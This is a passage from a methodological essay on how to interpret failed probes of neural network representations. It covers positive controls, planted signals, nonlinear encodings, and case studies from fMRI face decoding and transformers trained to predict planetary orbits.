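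A probe's sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the probe finds 9 of 10 values known to be present, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to almost 100%, and the probability that a value is present when the probe fails to find it could be anywhere from below 1% to 32%. If the probe finds 90 of 100, the range for that probability narrows to between 5% and 16%.

### Positive controls and planted values

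The simplest way to measure a probe's sensitivity is to use the same probe on a value known to be present. For example, before concluding that a model has not computed a sum at the equals sign, a researcher can train the same probe to read one of the two numbers being added there. This control should use the same layer, number of examples and range of values. Even then, the control may be too easy, since the model may store that number in a simpler form than the sum.

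Planting a value gives more control. The researcher adds it to the hidden state along a chosen direction:

h′ = h + α · z · u

In this formula, z is the value rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, u is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength. The researcher retrains the probe at several strengths and looks for the detection floor, the smallest strength that the probe reliably detects.

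If the activations vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, the best linear probe for the planted value has an R² of α² / (α² + σ²), which is 0.5 when α equals σ. But by the earlier least-squares calculation, a probe fitted to 4,096 activations on 4,500 examples scores above zero only if the best possible R² is above about 0.91. The planted signal's strength α would have to be more than three times σ to reach that, so a failed probe would be little evidence against a weaker signal.

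*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* reports a detection floor of this kind. The paper tested whether certain descriptors of partly trained networks add anything to conventional measurements, and found too little to distinguish them from a placebo. It then added a known signal at five strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real descriptors. The paper therefore makes no claim about weaker signals, or about signals that a linear method would miss.

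*Excess Separability* likewise recommends reporting a detection floor with every negative result. In two simulations, its method found 86% and 78% of planted effects of strength 1.5 and all planted effects of strength 3, but it was unreliable below strength 1.

Planting a known value can also show whether a measuring tool is broken. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how fast a model's loss grows along different directions. The method returned an exponent of 2 for every direction, which could have meant that it always returns 2. But it returned 4.00 for a direction with fourth-power growth that was planted in the same model.

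### A feature hidden from linear probes

Probes can also be tested on networks built to encode features in a known way. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set a puzzle using one in 2026. A frozen language model turns a short text into 384 numbers, from which a five-layer MLP predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions food or a country. At the second layer, linear probes were more than 97% accurate on seven of the features. On the eighth, country, a linear probe was 43% accurate, slightly worse than guessing, while an MLP probe was 96% accurate.

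The network stores food and country along the same direction. The table gives a simplified version of the code.

| The text mentions | Position along the direction |
|---|---|
| Food but no country | +3 |
| Food and a country | +1 |
| A country but no food | −1 |
| Neither | −3 |

The sign of a text's position encodes food, and its distance from zero encodes whether the text has a country. The average position is zero both for texts with a country and for texts without one, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing about country. In the real network, the squared position alone predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976.

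Food would have been a misleading positive control here. It is represented in the same layer as country, and even along the same direction, but a linear probe reads it almost perfectly. A researcher who measured the probe's sensitivity on food would therefore have taken its failure on country as strong evidence that the model lacks that value. A positive control has to be represented in the form that the missing value might take, and when that form is unknown, the researcher needs controls in several forms.

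Other evidence would have shown that the network still represented country at the second layer, where the linear probe failed. The network's answers about country were more than 95% accurate, and a linear probe could read country again at the third layer. Changing a single nonlinear coordinate of the second layer also flipped the network's answer.

The puzzle proves that such codes are possible, but not that they are common. One solver tried to hide sentiment in the same layer by placing positive texts on a ring around the negative ones. The ring formed, but a linear probe on the whole layer still read sentiment with 93% accuracy, because other activations still contained some information about it.

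A positive control can also test a whole experiment. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asks whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. A model might fail to report a change because it lacks the ability, or because the change left no trace. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe detected the change with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was a trace to report. The researchers also ran the full test on a model they had trained to report such changes, to confirm that the scoring would detect a correct report.

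### What the other checks rule out

A probe that passes its positive controls can still miss a quantity that the model represents. Trying several output forms guards against misses like that of the logarithmic probe for prices in BERT. For a number, a reasonable set is the raw value, its logarithm, ordered bins, separate digits and at least one circular or wave-based output.

An MLP whose size, learning rate and penalty are chosen on validation data tests whether the value lies along a curve or depends on a product of activations. The MLP needs a positive control of its own, such as a planted value that only a nonlinear function can read. Otherwise, its failure may only mean that it was hard to train.

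A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of training examples, tests for a shortage of data. If R² is 0.10 with 10,000 examples, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.38 with 40,000, more data would probably raise it further. If it stays near 0.10 throughout, more data of the same kind is unlikely to improve that probe much. For a linear probe without regularisation, the curve has to extend to many more examples than the number of activations the probe reads.

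Training the probe repeatedly, with different random starting weights and data splits, rules out bad luck in training as the reason it failed. If eight runs of an MLP probe fail and two succeed on fresh test data, the hidden state contains something that this family of probes can read, but the average score would hide it.

Training a predictor on the input alone also helps to interpret a failed probe. If a strong predictor fails on the input too, the target may be unpredictable or the labels wrong, and the probe's failure is little evidence about the model. If the same kind of predictor succeeds on the input but fails on the hidden state, the value is harder to read from the hidden state than from the input.

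Finally, the confidence interval for the probe's accuracy must exclude any effect large enough to matter. Suppose a probe is right on 50% of a balanced two-class test set. With 100 test examples, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the probe's true accuracy might be a useful 58%. With 1,000 examples, the interval is about 47% to 53%. If the researcher decided beforehand that anything under 55% is too weak to matter, only the larger test supports a negative conclusion. Both intervals describe only the trained probe, so they don't rule out a better probe.

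Researchers have to set the smallest effect of interest before they see the result. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, acknowledges that its authors did not do this. It therefore reports which effects its intervals exclude, without claiming that the remaining ones are negligible.

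### Evidence from the model's answers and from interventions

A model's answers can be evidence that it represents a value, even before anyone trains a probe. If the model reliably answers new questions that seem to require the value, a researcher might start with a 90% probability that the value is present. If a probe with 90% sensitivity then fails to find it, that probability falls only to 49%, whereas a starting probability of 50% would fall to 10%. The answers could still come from a shortcut, so the questions should include cases where the shortcut and the value give different answers.

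Wrong answers are weaker evidence that a model lacks a value, because the model may represent the correct value and still output a wrong one, as Gemma perhaps did with its sums.

Probe scores can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 language models to recover the grammatical trees of sentences. They then tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Across the models, scores from one standard probe explained only about 5% of the variation in test accuracy. For some of the hardest sentence pairs, they also checked whether the probe had found the grammatical link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases.

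This is also a negative result, and its confidence interval is wide. Based on the published slope and significance level, a probe score 10 points higher could correspond to anything from slightly lower accuracy to accuracy about 3 points higher. Agarwal and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a low probe score does not imply poor grammar, but they cannot rule out a modest relationship between probe score and accuracy.

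Activation patching and other interventions can reveal a value that a probe missed, but an intervention that has no effect needs a positive control as much as a failed probe does.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how sensitive such a test was on Pythia, a family of small language models. For each concept, the researchers removed the direction that should matter most for predicting the concept's word. They checked whether their test detected the damage, and whether the removal had hurt other predictions more than the intended one.

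| Model and layer | Test registered the damage | Other predictions suffered more |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

The removal rarely worked as intended in that layer, so the 7% does not mean that the test was insensitive. The paper accepts the control only for the two layers of the smaller model. The test's sensitivity in the larger model remains unknown, and a sensitivity measured in one model or layer may not hold in another.

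### Face identity in brain scans

Neuroscientists have tested a negative decoding result against direct recordings from neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, each containing many neurons. Researchers train decoders on the pattern across these blocks, much as they train probes on a model's activations. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared such decoders with electrode recordings from areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces.

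*Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, by Neuroskeptic, describes a study in which monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. Four monkeys were recorded with electrodes and five were scanned, with one monkey in both groups. A decoder applied to the scans could identify the viewing angle in all the face areas, but not whose face it was. Yet neurons in the areas nearest the front carried strong information about identity. In one of these areas, AL, neurons encoded both angle and identity, but the decoder found only the angle.

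Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neurons are arranged. Suppose a block contains 100 neurons and each responds to only one of the five men. If the neurons are evenly mixed, 20 respond to each man, and the block's total activity is the same whichever face appears. If 60 respond to the same man, his face produces a stronger signal. Neurons that prefer the same angle cluster together, while those that prefer the same man are more scattered.

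Viewing angle served as a positive control with the same scanner, animals and images, and the decoder could read it. But this control measured sensitivity only to clustered information, and food would have been a similarly limited control for linear probes in the puzzle network. The negative result supports the claim that this decoder could not read identity from these scans, but not the claim that the face areas lack identity information, which is false.

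fMRI can sometimes reveal identity. *The neural representation of personally familiar and unfamiliar faces*, a study of people, decoded individual identities in a wide network of brain areas. The paper suggests that it found a more extensive network than earlier studies most likely because it had more participants.

### Newtonian force in a model of orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a transformer trained to predict orbits had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. The model had 109 million weights, learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, and predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

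The researchers fine-tuned the model to output forces and examined how it generalised, rather than training a probe on its frozen hidden states. In one test, they gave it the force vectors at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the vectors at the other points poorly. In another, they trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and none of them was the true law.

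Vafa and colleagues included a positive control, a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled examples. The formula-search program recovered Newton's law from the control's predictions in all five samples, so the labels and the search were good enough to find the law. But the control bypassed the transformer, and therefore does not show how often fine-tuning would reveal a force law that a transformer did represent.

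The control also had an advantage over the model because it received the planets' masses directly. The model received positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), but a planet with a typical mass in these simulations moves its star by only about 0.0001 units. The positions therefore revealed almost nothing about most planets' masses. To make up for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two labelled forces from each test system.

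Planet masses varied by a factor of 10,000, star masses by 10 and orbit sizes by 140, so two forces could differ by a factor of about two billion. Vafa and colleagues selected the model by its mean squared error on the raw forces, so large forces dominated the choice. Learning the law for weak forces would have reduced a model's error by almost nothing.

Neither problem explains the whole result. For the arrows, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each orbit to a maximum of 1, which removed the differences in mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements reveal more about those masses. The program again produced a wrong formula, m₁ / eʳ.

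In their Othello experiments, they fine-tuned a trained transformer on small sets of arbitrary labels and checked whether it gave the same output for different lists of moves that lead to the same board. It scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained transformer. Yet the trained model learned to predict which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained one, so its training had taught it something useful about the board. Nanda and colleagues had also read the board almost perfectly from a similar model. A model can therefore do poorly on the fine-tuning test even if it represents much of the quantity in question.

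Vafa and colleagues had a fair reason to choose fine-tuning, since a probe may read many quantities that a model does not use. Their test addresses whether the model relies on Newton's law when it learns a new task. Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that they asked whether models have made the leap from predictions to world models so far, not whether they can.

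*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the way the model receives positions. The model has a separate embedding for each of 7,000 steps along each axis, and a linear probe on these embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map of positions cannot compute distances or forces.

The probe's R² of 0.86 would mean a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A model that represented positions this roughly could not predict them with an R² above 0.9999. As with the numbers in OLMo 2 32B, the embeddings must contain more information than this probe recovered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear, and a wave-based probe would be a natural next test.

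They also trained new models on exact coordinates, with the star's pull fixed. Their linear probes gave these results:

| Positions the model could use | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context leads the model to compute forces, as Newton did, while a long one leads it to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. But a probe with an R² of 0.9 still recovers most of the variance in force, and without a nonlinear probe, the gap in R² could reflect how the model encodes force. The forces in these orbits also varied by a factor of up to about 1,300, so R² depends mostly on the points nearest the star, where the force is strongest. Liu and colleagues report no force probe on the later layers of the original model, so it remains unclear whether its hidden states encode force.

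In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test on force arrows with models they trained in different ways. They measured the cosine of the angle between the true and predicted arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.337 with ordinary training and 0.544 when the model received positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own hidden states would change.

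The test can therefore detect differences between models. But the better model still scored well below 1, and Christou and colleagues trained it from only one random start. No one has yet shown that a transformer known to represent force would pass the test.

Together, these studies support the claim that a transformer trained in the ordinary way does not readily apply Newton's law when it learns a new task from few examples, but they do not show that its hidden states do not represent force. Showing that would require frozen probes with several output forms, including logarithms, and a positive control that passes through the transformer.

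### The evidence each claim needs

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence in addition to that for the claims about probes above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This probe did not read the value. | A held-out score whose interval excludes any effect worth caring about |
| No probe of this family can read it from this hidden state. | A flat learning curve, tuned settings, repeated runs, and detection of planted values in a form the family can read |
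| The value is not in an easily usable form in this hidden state. | Failure of several output forms and a tuned MLP, with positive controls for each plausible code |
| The model does not use the value for this task. | Answers that do not depend on the value in new cases, and interventions without effect that pass their own positive controls and cover possible copies |
| The hidden state contains no information about the value. | A proof that the value is independent of everything the hidden state can draw on, such as a number that appears only later in the text |
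| The model lacks the value. | The same proof for every layer and token; for a value that the prompt determines, at most evidence that no layer or token holds it in a usable form |
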